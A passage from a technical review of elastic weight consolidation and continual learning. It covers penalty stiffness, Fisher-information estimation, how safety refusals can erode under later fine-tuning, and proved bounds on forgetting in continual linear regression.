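Rising stiffness can also make training itself fail. For a penalty of (K/2)(θ − θ_old)², one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

new distance from the anchor = (1 − ηK) × old distance

If ηK is below 1, the weight moves smoothly back toward the anchor. If ηK is between 1 and 2, the weight overshoots but lands closer each time. Above 2, each step moves it further from the anchor, and training diverges. The new task's loss adds its own curvature, a, so the full stability condition is η(a + K) < 2.

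Suppose every task has a curvature of 5 on some weight, each update adds a matching penalty, and η = 0.01. During update 5 the total curvature is 25, and η times that total is 0.25, which is safe. During update 50 the total is 250 and the product is 2.5. Each step then multiplies the distance from the minimum by −1.5, so after ten steps the distance is about 58 times as large. Training would have begun to diverge at update 41, even though the developer hadn't changed any settings.

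The stiffest weight limits the learning rate for the entire network. Maltoni and Lomonaco (2018), in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*, measured the Fisher information in an image network and found that a small number of weights had far higher values than the rest. Lowering the learning rate to accommodate those few weights slows learning on all the others. For example, in a direction where the new task's loss has a curvature of 0.1 and the penalty is negligible, 1,000 steps cover 63% of the distance to the optimum at a learning rate of 0.01, but 9.5% at 0.001. Learning can therefore stall even on weights that no earlier task used.

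The margin for stability can be narrow, as in the digit tests by Raghunathan and colleagues. With their λ of 500 and later learning rate of 0.005, the penalty alone becomes unstable on any weight whose averaged Fisher information exceeds 0.8. At the learning rate of 0.1 that they used for the first task, the threshold would have been 0.04. They also capped the size of the gradient, which prevents a runaway step but doesn't make an unstable penalty converge.

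### Remedies and what they cost

Maltoni and Lomonaco ran into these problems while training networks to recognize 50 objects introduced over nine batches. In their original forms, EWC and two related methods either failed to learn consistently from batch to batch or forgot too much. For EWC, the researchers divided the summed Fisher information by the number of batches so far and capped every value at 0.001. The largest λ that avoids overshooting is then 1/(η × cap), or 100,000 at a learning rate η of 0.01. The cap keeps extreme values from limiting λ, so a developer can raise it enough to protect the many weights of moderate importance.

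Capping gives the same protection to a weight slightly above the cap and one at fifty times the cap. Averaging dilutes the protection of any weight that matters to only one task. Suppose a weight has a Fisher information of 0.05 for refusing harmful requests and zero for everything else. After 50 tasks its average is 0.001, which equals the cap, but after 1,750 tasks it is 0.00003, or 3% of the cap. Maltoni and Lomonaco acknowledge the dilution and rely on a well-chosen cap to offset it, which works over nine batches but not over hundreds of updates. For tasks of equal curvature, averaging also keeps the stiffness constant, so drift builds up as it does with an ordinary moving anchor.

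Decaying the accumulated penalty makes the stiffness level off, but the oldest tasks fade. Rahman, Bose and Chakrabartty (2023), in *On-device synaptic memory consolidation using Fowler-Nordheim quantum-tunneling*, studied this trade-off in hardware. They built an electronic memory element that becomes harder to change each time it is used, much as a weight does under EWC. In a network of 1,000 of these elements, the number of random patterns remembered fell to zero as the network reached capacity. When they applied a voltage that partly restored the elements' plasticity after each pattern, the network kept learning and remembered a steady number of patterns, but each memory began to fade earlier.

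Decaying the penalty helps only if some weights matter more than others. In the random-pattern problem, all the weights are equally stiff, so a decayed penalty has exactly the same effect as a lower learning rate. According to the calculation behind the table, a network trained this way retains no more patterns in the long run than one trained with plain gradient descent.

An implicit step removes the numerical problem without changing the penalty. The developer computes the penalty's pull at the position after the step instead of before it, which gives

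new distance = (old distance − ηg)/(1 + ηK)

where g is now the slope of the new task's loss at the current weights. The divisor is always greater than 1, so a larger K only makes the step smaller, however high the learning rate is for the penalty. Because EWC treats each weight separately, the division adds almost no cost. But the objective still has its minimum in the same place, and a fully trained update still moves the weight by about g/K. The implicit step cures the divergence and leaves the stall.

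*Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* suggests restoring movement directly by briefly raising the temperature, which adds noise to training, to keep the rate of barrier crossing constant as the barrier grows. Noise strong enough to move the weights to a new solution could also dislodge them from earlier ones.

*From Weights to Features* (2026) describes a method for language models that penalizes changes in internal features instead of weights. Each feature can change by a set amount without penalty, and another term requires the model to keep learning the new task. The method measures change from the checkpoint left by the previous task, so this allowance resets with each update. A hundred updates that all push a feature the same way could move it by a hundred times that amount without penalty.

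### Adding neurons

The growing network of Raghunathan and colleagues adds capacity instead of freeing it. It adds neurons to a layer when nearly all of the layer's neurons produce independent signals and most of its weights matter more to the current task than weights have typically mattered in the past. A new neuron starts with outgoing weights of zero, so adding it doesn't change the network's outputs. Its weights start with zero Fisher information, so they are completely free to change.

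For random patterns, a network that grows with each task provably learns the new pattern entirely through the new neurons and leaves the old output weights untouched. This doesn't guarantee that the old answers are preserved, because a new neuron also responds to old inputs. The weight that corrects the newest answer can disturb an earlier one by a similar amount, particularly when the layer gains only one neuron at a time. In experiments with shuffled digits, the disturbance was slight. When the neurons added during one task were removed, accuracy on earlier tasks stayed the same or rose a little, while accuracy on the task itself fell most.

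Neurons have to be added at the right time. On a shorter sequence of ten digit tasks, the full method reached 79.4% with about 49,000 weights. Adding a fixed number of neurons for every task reached 53.8% with about 76,000 weights. Using only the test for independent signals reached 81.2%, but the network grew to about 357,000 weights.

In the theory, the layer grows in proportion to the number of patterns, so memory and compute use keep rising as the sequence continues. The method so far applies only to simple fully connected networks. Raghunathan and colleagues expect it to extend to the architectures behind language models but haven't tested this.

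### When stiffness is the wanted result

Stiffening is useful when tasks conflict, because it keeps EWC close to the result of joint training, but it does harm when the new task doesn't conflict with the old ones. For example, a new programming library doesn't conflict with what a model learned from tax law, yet *From Weights to Features* points out that EWC penalizes every change, including those the new task needs. A developer can check how much learning the penalty has prevented by training a copy of the model on the same new data without the penalty.

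Some behaviour should resist new data, such as refusing to help with a cyberattack. The useful stiffness there comes from the safety training, and later tasks add little to it. Suppose that the original training gives the weights that govern refusals a stiffness of 100, that each of the next 49 updates adds 1 to the stiffness of every weight in the network, and that the fiftieth update has a curvature of 1.

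| Share of the gap closed by update 50 | Weights that govern refusals | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Stiffness from all earlier training | 0.7% | 2% |
| Stiffness from the original training only | 1% | 100% |

The accumulated penalty from later tasks barely changes how fast the refusal weights move in this update, but it nearly stops learning everywhere else. Dropping the accumulated penalty removes protection for the 49 tasks in between, which may be acceptable if the developer can retrain on them. The penalty on the refusal weights would also need a fixed anchor.

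Strong protection also makes refusals harder to improve. A developer may need to stop a model from refusing ordinary medical questions, or teach it to refuse harmful requests disguised in a way the original training didn't cover. The penalty resists both changes as it would any new task. Because the developer has probably kept the original safety examples, one solution is to lift the safety penalty for these updates and train on the old and new examples together.

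## What the stored Fisher information leaves unprotected

EWC can constrain a network so strongly that it barely learns and still fail to preserve an old behaviour, because the constraint may fall on the wrong weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested for this problem in their original work. They trained a network on one Atari game, added random noise to its weights and measured how far the score fell. Noise scaled by the inverse of the Fisher information, which disturbs seemingly unimportant weights more, lowered the score less than uniform noise did. The Fisher information therefore does partly reflect a weight's importance.

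They then added noise only where the Fisher information implied that it would not change the network's output at all. In theory this should have been harmless, but it hurt the score about as much as the inverse-Fisher noise. They concluded that EWC was overconfident that certain weights were unimportant, and thought this was probably the main limitation of their implementation.

### Confident predictions leave small gradients

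Fisher information comes from gradients, and a model that is nearly certain of the right answer has very small ones. A classifier or language model gives each possible output a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the usual training loss with respect to the score of output k is

p_k − y_k

where p_k is the probability the model gives to that output, and y_k is 1 for the correct output and 0 for the others. If the model gives the correct output a probability of 0.99, the derivative is −0.01, and the square that enters the Fisher information is 0.0001. At a probability of 0.5 the square is 0.25, or 2,500 times as large.

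These figures are for the empirical Fisher, which uses the correct output from the dataset. The true Fisher uses outputs sampled from the model's predictions, so 1% of the time the output is a different one and the derivative is 0.99. The average squared derivative is then p(1 − p) = 0.0099, which is 99 times the empirical value but only about 1/25 of the value at p = 0.5.

A small Fisher value is accurate very close to the old weights, where a slight change hardly affects a near-certain answer, but it understates the effect of larger changes. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 99% of the time and an update cuts this to 50%. The KL divergence between the two versions is 0.64 nats. EWC's quadratic approximation gives 0.10 nats with the true Fisher and 0.001 with the empirical Fisher.

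Raising the penalty strength cannot correct this for every task at once. Suppose a model refuses with 99% confidence and answers tax questions with 90% confidence, and both behaviors depend equally on one weight. Their empirical Fisher values are 0.0001 and 0.01, while the true values are 0.0099 and 0.09. Setting λ = 99 gives the refusals the right stiffness but gives the tax answers eleven times too much. Five tasks like the tax task would then stiffen the weight as much as 55 should.

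In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) reverse the sign of every score when computing the Fisher information. If a model with two outputs gives the correct one a probability of 0.99, the reversal changes that probability to 0.01. The derivative then has a size of 0.99 and its square is 0.98, so confident examples count heavily. Liu and Chang tested the change on 100 classes of small images, split equally among several tasks. The table gives the accuracy over all classes after the last task.

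| Number of tasks | EWC | Online EWC | EWC with reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.8% | 26.1% | 46.9% |
| 10 | 10.6% | 17.5% | 29.4% |
| 20 | 5.5% | 11.5% | 18.0% |

The reversal helped at every sequence length, but its lead over EWC shrank from 29 points to 12.5 as the number of tasks grew. Liu and Chang also trained a model on four tasks that combine images and text. Accuracy on the first task fell from about 68% to 18.7% with EWC and to 33.6% with the reversal. Both versions reached about 59% on the last task, so the extra protection did not interfere with learning the new task.

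Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, traces the problem to how the empirical Fisher weights old examples. The empirical Fisher multiplies each example's contribution by the squared size of its gradient at the model's output. Wiest's method divides this factor out, so well-learned and badly learned examples count about equally. On ImageNet-R, an image-recognition benchmark, this raised final accuracy by 2.00 percentage points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). Wiest chose the penalty strengths on separate validation data and used ten different class orders. On TRACE, a set of language tasks, the two methods performed about the same.

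In Wiest's wider comparison, the advantage of reversing the scores over EWC depended on the task. Reversal did much better at marking out objects in images, the same on TRACE, and slightly worse on ImageNet-R (56.9% against 59.8%).

The hidden weighting also gives mislabelled examples too much influence. Wiest trained a small network on two classes after flipping 5% of the labels. The mislabelled examples accounted for 78% of the total importance under the empirical Fisher and 5% under the new method. If one example in twenty in a safety dataset wrongly showed the model complying, the penalty might mostly protect the weights that matter for fitting those wrong examples.

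Wiest's correction still gives too little weight to the most confident examples. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds 1% of the median squared gradient to each divisor, so an example with a hundredth of the typical remaining error counts only about 1% as much as a typical example.

Lim and See (2026), in *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging*, ran into the extreme case while training a model to forecast battery wear. When they computed the Fisher information after training had converged, the EWC penalty was about a ten-thousandth of the training loss and had no effect. They instead computed it at the tenth pass through the data, while the gradients were still large. This makes the penalty active, but the importance values are then measured at weights the model no longer has.

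### How the calculation changes the result

Researchers compute the Fisher information in several ways and often don't say which they used. To compare them, van de Ven trained an image network on five tasks of two classes each, with 30 random seeds per method. The table shows the accuracy at each method's best penalty strength.

| Fisher calculation | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
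| Every possible label, all examples | 84.9% | 972 s |
| Every possible label, 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 s |
| One label sampled from the model | 83.8% | 817 s |
| Label from the dataset (empirical) | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Label from the dataset, squared once per batch | 83.4% | 667 s |
| No EWC | 69.5% | 627 s |

The exact calculation did best, even on only 500 examples. But each EWC figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the ranking among the methods is much less certain than their lead over training without EWC. On handwritten digits, all five reached about 99%.

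The best penalty strength, λ, varied far more between methods than the accuracy did. The batch method adds up the gradients of many examples before squaring, so gradients of opposite sign cancel. On the digits it needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact method did. A developer who copied λ from work that calculated the Fisher information differently could make the penalty 100 times too weak, and every update would then move the stiff weights about 100 times too far.

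This also matters for Liu and Chang's results, because they ran their image experiments in PyCIL, a software library that van de Ven lists among those using the batch method. If EWC's λ did not suit that method, EWC would look weaker than it is.

Even a crude estimate of the Fisher information is useful. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaced it with the running record of squared gradients that many optimizers already keep during training. After rescaling, both this substitute and the usual Fisher information worked significantly better in EWC than a penalty that treated all weights alike.

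### One task can swamp the others

Confidence affects the size of the Fisher information, so the order of training does too. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured the Fisher information of refusals before and after safety training. Safety training reduced its largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction, about a hundredfold in most layers. They interpret this as a flatter safety geometry. The p − y formula suggests a simpler cause, that a model trained on thousands of refusals gives them a high probability and so has small gradients on them.

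If a developer adds each task's raw Fisher values to a running total, a later task that the model learned less thoroughly can count a hundred times as much as the refusals. One task with values 100 times the usual size would still make up two thirds of the total after 50 tasks, and about 5% after 1,750.

Rescaling each task's Fisher information to a common size, as online EWC does, prevents this. Zhang and colleagues scale each task's average to match the first task's, because scaling every average to 1 would have changed the effect of λ by several orders of magnitude in their experiments. Rescaling does not correct the imbalance between confident and uncertain examples within each task.

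### Weights that act together

EWC stores one importance value per weight and does not record how weights combine. Suppose an old behaviour depends only on the sum of 1,000 weights, each with a Fisher value of 1. If each weight moves by 0.01 in the same direction, the sum changes by 10 and the true quadratic loss is ½ × 10² = 50. EWC's penalty is ½ × 1,000 × 0.01² = 0.05, a thousand times too small. If half the weights rise by 0.01 and half fall by 0.01, the behaviour does not change, but the penalty is still 0.05.

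Refusals may be especially vulnerable to this error. Guo and colleagues measured Fisher information before their safety training and found that a single direction in each block of weights held on average 49% of it for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. In the second-to-last layer, the figures were 72% and 22%. If such a direction spreads over many weights, a separate value for each weight describes it poorly.

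This error is largest early in a sequence. If later tasks depend on unrelated combinations of the same 1,000 weights, each adds stiffness in every direction, including the one that matters to the first task. The penalty in that direction is 1,000 times too weak after one task, about 21 times too weak after 50 and 1.6 times too weak after 1,750. By then, early updates may already have harmed the first task, and the added stiffness that reduces the error also hinders new learning.

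A fuller matrix corrects some of this. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) keeps the interactions within each layer, which it describes as the most important, and treats different layers as independent. It approximates each layer's matrix as a Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has 10¹² entries and the two small ones have 2 million in total, compared with 1 million for EWC. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applies the same approximation to fine-tuning. For diffusion models, which generate images, *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) stores only the Fisher matrix's dominant direction, which takes little computation to find because of how these models are trained.

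### An estimate that goes out of date

EWC never refreshes the Fisher information it stores at the end of a task. *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning* (2023) tested how far from a task's final weights a quadratic approximation of the task's loss stays accurate, and found that it holds within a fairly large region but breaks down outside it. Each update can move the model closer to the edge of that region, so the approximation error grows with drift.

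The true Fisher value for refusals rises as the behaviour weakens, from 0.0099 at 99% confidence to 0.09 at 90% and 0.25 at 50%, while the stored value stays the same. Suppose the model starts at 99% and each update lowers the log-odds of refusing by 0.5. The first update lowers the refusal rate by 0.6 percentage points, the fifth by 4 and the tenth by 12. The anchor of the single EWC penalty moves with the model, so the refusal task's stored value penalizes the tenth update no more than the first.

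Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on 100 harmless examples and found that the steepest curvature for refusals in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold. In a model trained on science questions, the steepest curvature for those questions rose 1.2-fold. A Fisher estimate stored just after safety training would have been badly out of date after one short update.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model whose safety depends on a few steep directions in weight space. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task may not push the weights in those directions at first, but the curvature of the new task's loss can bend the path into them. Under the paper's assumptions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time can multiply it by 16. The paper argues that defences based on the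 initial state fail for this reason. EWC is less exposed than a defence that checks only the first gradient, because it penalizes movement throughout training, but it resists the turn only if the stored Fisher values are large enough in the steep directions.

### Refusals and other rare behaviour

The Fisher information is an average over examples, so it can easily miss rare behaviour. Suppose that one example in 1,000 calls for a refusal, which the model gives with 99% confidence, and that it answers the others with 90% confidence. If both kinds of output are equally sensitive to a weight, the refusals contribute about one nine-thousandth as much to its true Fisher information as the other examples do. If the developer estimates the Fisher information from 500 random examples, the sample has a 61% chance of containing no refusals. In that case, any weight that matters only to refusals gets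 a value of zero, and updates can move it freely.

Further updates don't correct the omission. If later datasets on tax law and programming contain no refusals, they add stiffness to the weights those subjects use but not to weights that only refusals use.

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) avoids the dilution by treating safety training as a separate earlier task. It computes the Fisher information on safety data and anchors the penalty at the safety-trained weights. In the paper's tests, the method that best preserved safety replayed stored safety examples and penalized changes in the model's scores on them, without using Fisher information. This method kept measuring the behaviour as the weights moved.

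Averaging can hide a behaviour even within a safety dataset. Wiest notes that a single importance value per weight can hide sensitivity confined to a few inputs, such as harmful requests in one language. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) similarly finds that a weak, uniform KL penalty fails to preserve the model's confidence in the few words that carry a refusal. Its method constrains those words more strongly than the rest.

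A developer who has kept some safety examples can repeat the Atari test on refusals by adding noise only to the weights with the lowest stored Fisher values and counting how many refusals remain. Repeating the test after every few updates would also show when the Fisher estimate has gone out of date.

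## Bounds on forgetting when one model can fit every task

EWC has to estimate which weights matter to old tasks. Other work, mostly mathematical, analyzes how much a model forgets when the developer has no such estimate and either penalizes all weight changes equally or uses no penalty. This work assumes that one setting of the weights solves every task perfectly, which rules out conflicting tasks and noisy data.

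### Continual linear regression

Nearly all the proofs concern linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. Task m consists of a matrix X_m, with one row per example and one column per weight, and a list y_m of correct answers. Its loss is

L_m(θ) = ½ ‖X_m θ − y_m‖²

In each of k updates, the developer picks one of M tasks and minimizes its loss plus the moving-anchor penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ_old‖². When λ = 0, the developer trains until the model solves the task exactly.

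Tasks are jointly realizable if a single setting θ* of the model's weights gives the right answer on every example of every task. This is plausible when the model has many more weights than there are examples.

The bounds in this section are all multiples of R²Δ². R is the largest norm of any task's data matrix, meaning the most that any X_m can stretch a weight vector of length 1, so R² is the steepest curvature of any task's loss. Δ is the distance from the starting weights to the nearest θ*. The average loss over the M tasks is at most 0.5 R²Δ² at the start and stays within that limit, because no update moves the model farther from θ*. A bound above 0.5 R²Δ² therefore gives no information.

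Without a penalty, the loss on a task is zero right after its update, so forgetting equals the current loss on the tasks seen so far. When the developer draws tasks at random, forgetting stays close to the average loss over all M tasks. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues proved that expected forgetting is at most twice the expected average loss one update earlier, plus R²Δ²/k (*From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, 2025).

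### Why the loss falls as updates accumulate

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) describes unpenalized training geometrically. The weights that solve a task form a flat surface in weight space, and gradient descent from the old weights ends at the nearest point on it. The surfaces of all the tasks meet at θ*.

The path to the nearest point on a flat surface meets the surface at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, each update therefore reduces the squared distance to θ* by exactly the square of the update's length. The squared distance starts at Δ² and can't fall below zero, so the squared lengths of all k updates add up to at most Δ². Over 100 updates, the average squared length is at most Δ²/100.

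If an update is short, the model had already nearly solved the task, because the loss on a task just before its update is at most R²/2 times the squared length of the update. Over k updates, this loss therefore averages at most R²Δ²/(2k). If the developer draws each task at random, the next task is a fair sample of all M tasks, so the same limit applies to the average loss over all of them, averaged over the checkpoints. For 100 updates, the limit is 0.005 R²Δ².

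The argument works because every update moves the model toward the same point, θ*, and random draws make the next task representative of the old ones. But it covers the average checkpoint, whereas a developer releases the last one. The last checkpoint may be worse than the average, because an update can raise the loss on other tasks even while it brings the weights closer to θ*. Mathematicians needed several more years to find the best possible rate for the last checkpoint.

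### A whole task as a single gradient step

Evron and colleagues showed in 2025 that solving a whole task is equivalent to taking one gradient step on a modified loss. In the one-weight model, for example, a penalized update on a task with curvature a closes a/(a + λ) of the gap between θ_old and the optimum, c. The modified loss ½ × a/(a + λ) × (θ − c)² has slope a/(a + λ) × (θ_old − c) at θ_old, so a gradient step with a learning rate of 1 closes the same share of the gap. With λ = 0, the modified curvature is 1 whatever the value of a, and the step lands exactly on c.

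With many weights, the same replacement applies separately in each direction. It is needed because no single learning rate could solve the original task in one step if the task's curvature were 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another.

If the tasks arrive in random order, the whole sequence becomes stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step uses a randomly chosen piece of the data, so theorems about SGD also apply to forgetting. But an unpenalized update corresponds to the largest step that doesn't overshoot the optimum, called the greedy step size. According to Attia, Schliserman and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, earlier theorems on SGD mostly required smaller steps and so did not cover this case.

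### Unpenalized training, 2022 to 2025

In 2022, Evron and colleagues showed that if the task order is arbitrary, forgetting can be close to its maximum however long the sequence is. If M tasks repeat in a fixed order, forgetting after k updates is at most M²/√k. In units where the maximum is 1, a cycle of ten tasks needs 10,000 updates, or 1,000 passes, before this bound becomes informative. According to Levinstein and colleagues, Kong and colleagues later proved a rate of M³/k. Ignoring constants, that bound would become informative after 1,000 updates.

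For tasks drawn at random, the 2022 bound on forgetting was the number of weights divided by k, the number of updates. This bound is useful for a model with 50 weights, but for a model with a billion weights it becomes useful only after about a billion updates.

The reduction to SGD removed the dependence on the size of the model. In 2025, Evron and colleagues proved that the expected average loss after k random draws is at most

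2R²Δ² / k^(1/4)

This falls slowly. It is 0.63 after 100 updates, which is uninformative, and drops below 0.5 only after 256.

They also proved the first bound for a random order in which every task appears once. Earlier results couldn't separate the effect of random order from the effect of seeing tasks again. The new bound, 7/(k − 1)^(1/4), tends to zero as the sequence grows, so random order alone is enough to prevent catastrophic forgetting in this setting. The bound is informative only for sequences of more than 38,000 tasks.

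### Adding a penalty

Levinstein and colleagues extended the reduction to penalized updates. A penalty reduces the effective step size, and smaller steps are easier to analyse. Let p = R²/(R² + λ), the share of the gap that one update closes in the steepest direction. For a fixed λ and random draws, they proved that

expected average loss ≤ R²Δ² × e / (2p(2 − p) × k^(1 − p(1 − p/4)))

where e is about 2.718. A stronger penalty makes p smaller, which brings the exponent of k closer to 1, so the bound falls faster as updates accumulate. But it also makes the factor in front larger, because the model learns less from each task.

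Levinstein and colleagues balance these effects by setting λ = R²(ln k − 1), so one update closes 1/ln k of the gap in the steepest direction. They simplify the resulting bound to 5R²Δ²(ln k)/k. For k = 100, λ is 3.6R² and the simplified bound is 0.23R²Δ², compared with 0.09R²Δ² from the full formula.

To remove the logarithm, they raise λ during the sequence. For update t of k, the schedule is

λ_t = (13R²/3) × (k + 1)/(k − t + 2)

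and the bound becomes 20R²Δ²/(k + 1). For k = 100, λ starts at 4.3R², reaches 8.4R² at update 50 and 36R² at update 90, and ends at 219R². The share of the gap that an update closes in the steepest direction falls from 19% to 0.5%. Most of the stiffening comes near the end, when there are few updates left to repair any damage from the latest task.

At k = 100, the rising schedule's bound is 0.20, only slightly below the 0.23 for a fixed λ. At k = 1,750, the bounds are 0.011 for the rising schedule and 0.021 for a fixed λ. The rising schedule also requires knowing k in advance. A developer who planned 100 updates and then wanted to continue would have to use λ = 438R² for update 101, and the formula divides by zero at update 102.

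Stopping training early can replace the penalty. With a learning rate of 0.001/R² and k = 100, the fixed version of the result uses about 245 gradient steps per task, while the scheduled version starts at 231 steps and ends at about 5.

The penalty has to be stronger if the tasks repeat in a fixed cycle. According to Levinstein and colleagues, λ must be 2MR²√(ln(k/M)) under an analysis by Cai and Diakonikolas. For ten tasks (M = 10) and 100 updates (k = 100), λ is about 30R², compared with 3.6R² when tasks are drawn at random.

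### The limit on any method

No method can guarantee an expected average loss that falls faster than 1/k, because some tasks may not have come up yet. If the developer draws 100 times from 100 tasks, any particular task has a 37% chance of never being drawn, in which case its loss can still be 0.5 R²Δ². That task can therefore add about 0.0018 R²Δ² to the expected average loss. With k draws from k tasks, it can add about 0.18 R²Δ²/k.

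Levinstein and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the loss on tasks the model has already seen. If the penalty treats all weights equally, then for any values of λ there are jointly realizable tasks for which this loss is at least proportional to 1/k, with a probability of at least one in ten. A penalty that uses the full curvature matrix prevents forgetting entirely, but it needs far more memory.

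### Whether the penalty was necessary

The rising schedule reached the best possible rate, but Levinstein and colleagues left open whether training needs the penalty to reach that rate or the penalty only made the proof easier.

Attia and colleagues had improved the rate without a penalty from 1/k^(1/4) to 1/√k, and their result also covers random orders without repeats. Dereziński and Dong then reached 1/k^(3/4) for random draws in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (2026). Their paper studies the Kaczmarz algorithm, a 1937 method for solving a system of linear equations one equation at a time. The algorithm is the same procedure as unpenalized continual regression with one example per task. Two months later, they proved the optimal rate, 1/k, in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026). Google's Gemini proposed the key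 inequality without a valid proof, and OpenAI's ChatGPT then proved it.

The proof bounds the last checkpoint's expected loss by analyzing the effect of removing single updates. That loss is proportional to how much one more update would reduce the expected squared distance to θ*. Because the developer draws tasks independently, a model after k updates has the same distribution as a model after k + 1 updates with any one of them removed. The reduction from the extra update therefore equals the average effect of removing one of the k + 1 updates. Dereziński and Dong showed that these effects add up to at most 3Δ², so the average is at most 3Δ²/(k + 1). For regression tasks, this gives an expected average loss of at most 1.5R²Δ²/(k + 1).

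Their theorem covers any random update that multiplies the remaining error in each direction by a factor between 0 and 1. Penalized updates with a constant λ are of this kind. Applied to them, the theorem gives

expected average loss ≤ R²Δ² × 1.5/(k + 1) × (R² + λ)² / (R²(R² + 2λ))

The table compares this with the 2025 formula for k = 100. Both columns are multiples of R²Δ².

| Penalty strength λ | Gap closed by one update, steepest direction | 2025 bound | Bound from the June 2026 theorem |
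|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.015 |
| R² | 50% | 0.14 | 0.020 |
| 3.6R² | 22% | 0.09 | 0.038 |
| 9R² | 10% | 0.11 | 0.078 |
| 99R² | 1% | 0.72 | 0.75 |

A moderate penalty looked much better than none under the 2025 formula, but under the newer theorem the guarantee is best at λ = 0 and gets worse as λ rises. Both results are upper limits on the loss, so they do not prove that unpenalized training does better on any given set of tasks. They do show that the penalty's advantage in the earlier bounds came from the method of proof.

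Schliserman and Koren (October 2026) gave a simpler proof of the 1/k rate for regression in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*. They conclude that expected forgetting in continual learning without a penalty is at most 10R²Δ²/k, or 0.10R²Δ² after 100 updates. Their proof also works for constant step sizes up to twice the greedy one.

They also extended the result beyond regression to any convex loss whose slope doesn't change too abruptly. The rate is then 1/k up to logarithmic factors, and they do not know whether those factors are necessary. The result covers linear classifiers trained with a very weak penalty on tasks that one classifier can get entirely right. In units of Δ², forgetting can never exceed 0.5, and the bound on expected forgetting is 129(1 + ln k)²/k. The bound therefore becomes informative only after about 34,000 updates, which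 would take more than 19 years at Cursor's pace.

Both 2026 proofs of the 1/k rate assume that tasks are drawn independently, so a task can come up more than once. For a random order in which each task appears once, the 1/√k rate of Attia and colleagues is still the fastest proved in these works for unpenalized training with a bound that doesn't depend on model size. The 2025 paper by Evron and colleagues also has a bound for this order that falls as 1/k, but it grows with the number of weights.

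### Two tasks at an angle

A model with two weights shows how the similarity of tasks affects forgetting. Each task has one example, so its solutions form a line in the plane, and the two lines cross at θ*. The angle between them measures how different the tasks are. Suppose that the model starts out solving task 1, which could be refusing harmful requests, and that the developer then trains on tasks 1 and 2 alternately with no penalty. After an even number of updates k, the loss on task 1 is

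½ R²Δ² × sin²(angle) × cos²(angle)^(k − 1)

| Angle between the tasks | After 2 updates | After 10 updates | After 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 15° | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.00003 |
| 45° | 0.125 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 75° | 0.031 | 0 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After one pass, tasks at an intermediate angle cause the most forgetting. Nearly identical tasks barely interfere with each other, and tasks at right angles don't interfere at all. With repetition, nearly identical tasks become the worst case, because each update moves the weights only slightly toward θ*. Evron et al. (2022) found the same pattern.

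For k updates, the worst angle has a squared sine of 1/k. For 100 updates, that angle is about 6° and the loss on task 1 is 0.0018. The worst-case loss falls as roughly 0.18/k, so no bound for unpenalized training can improve on the 1/k rate, even with only two tasks. The best proven bound for random draws, 0.015, is about eight times the 0.0018 loss.

### The order of many tasks

The same two-weight model can also forget badly. If it trains on 100 tasks whose lines are spread evenly over a quarter turn, in order of angle, each line is less than one degree from the last, so each update moves the weights very little. After the last update, the squared distance to θ* is still 98% of its initial value. The model solves the last task, whose line is at right angles to the first task's line, but its loss on the first task is 0.49, almost the maximum. The average loss over all 100 tasks is 0.24.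 Dividing the quarter turn into 10,000 steps instead would raise the average to about 0.25.

If the developer shuffles the same 100 tasks, the angles between successive lines are much larger. The squared distance to θ* shrinks by more than a quarter per update on average, and by the end of the sequence the loss on every task is practically zero.

A developer's real updates may be closer to the gradual order, because user requests and programming libraries change a little from month to month and each dataset resembles the one before it. According to the 2025 paper by Evron and colleagues, many popular benchmarks order their tasks at random, which by itself reduces forgetting, so they may make a method look better than it would on data that changes gradually.

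If random order helps because successive tasks differ, choosing the most different task each time might help more. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of doing this, training next on either the task that would move the weights farthest or the one with the highest current loss. Both rules reduced the average loss faster than random order, on artificial regression tasks and on tasks that each separated some classes of small photographs from others. The second rule worked just as well when the losses were estimated from only 1% of the data.

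The guarantees are weaker than the experiments suggest. Tsipory and colleagues constructed sets of tasks on which a single pass in such an order causes catastrophic forgetting, even as the number of tasks grows without limit. If tasks can repeat, the loss is bounded by a rate of 1/k^(1/3). They also propose mixing the rule with random choices, which keeps the guarantee that holds for random order.

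*Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) reports the opposite result from a sequence of two similar tasks and four dissimilar ones. Forgetting increased as the second similar task was moved further from the first, so keeping similar tasks together helped. The two results may be compatible, because a sequence of six tasks tests how well a model retains one early task, while Tsipory and colleagues measured how quickly the average over many tasks falls.

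### One task among many

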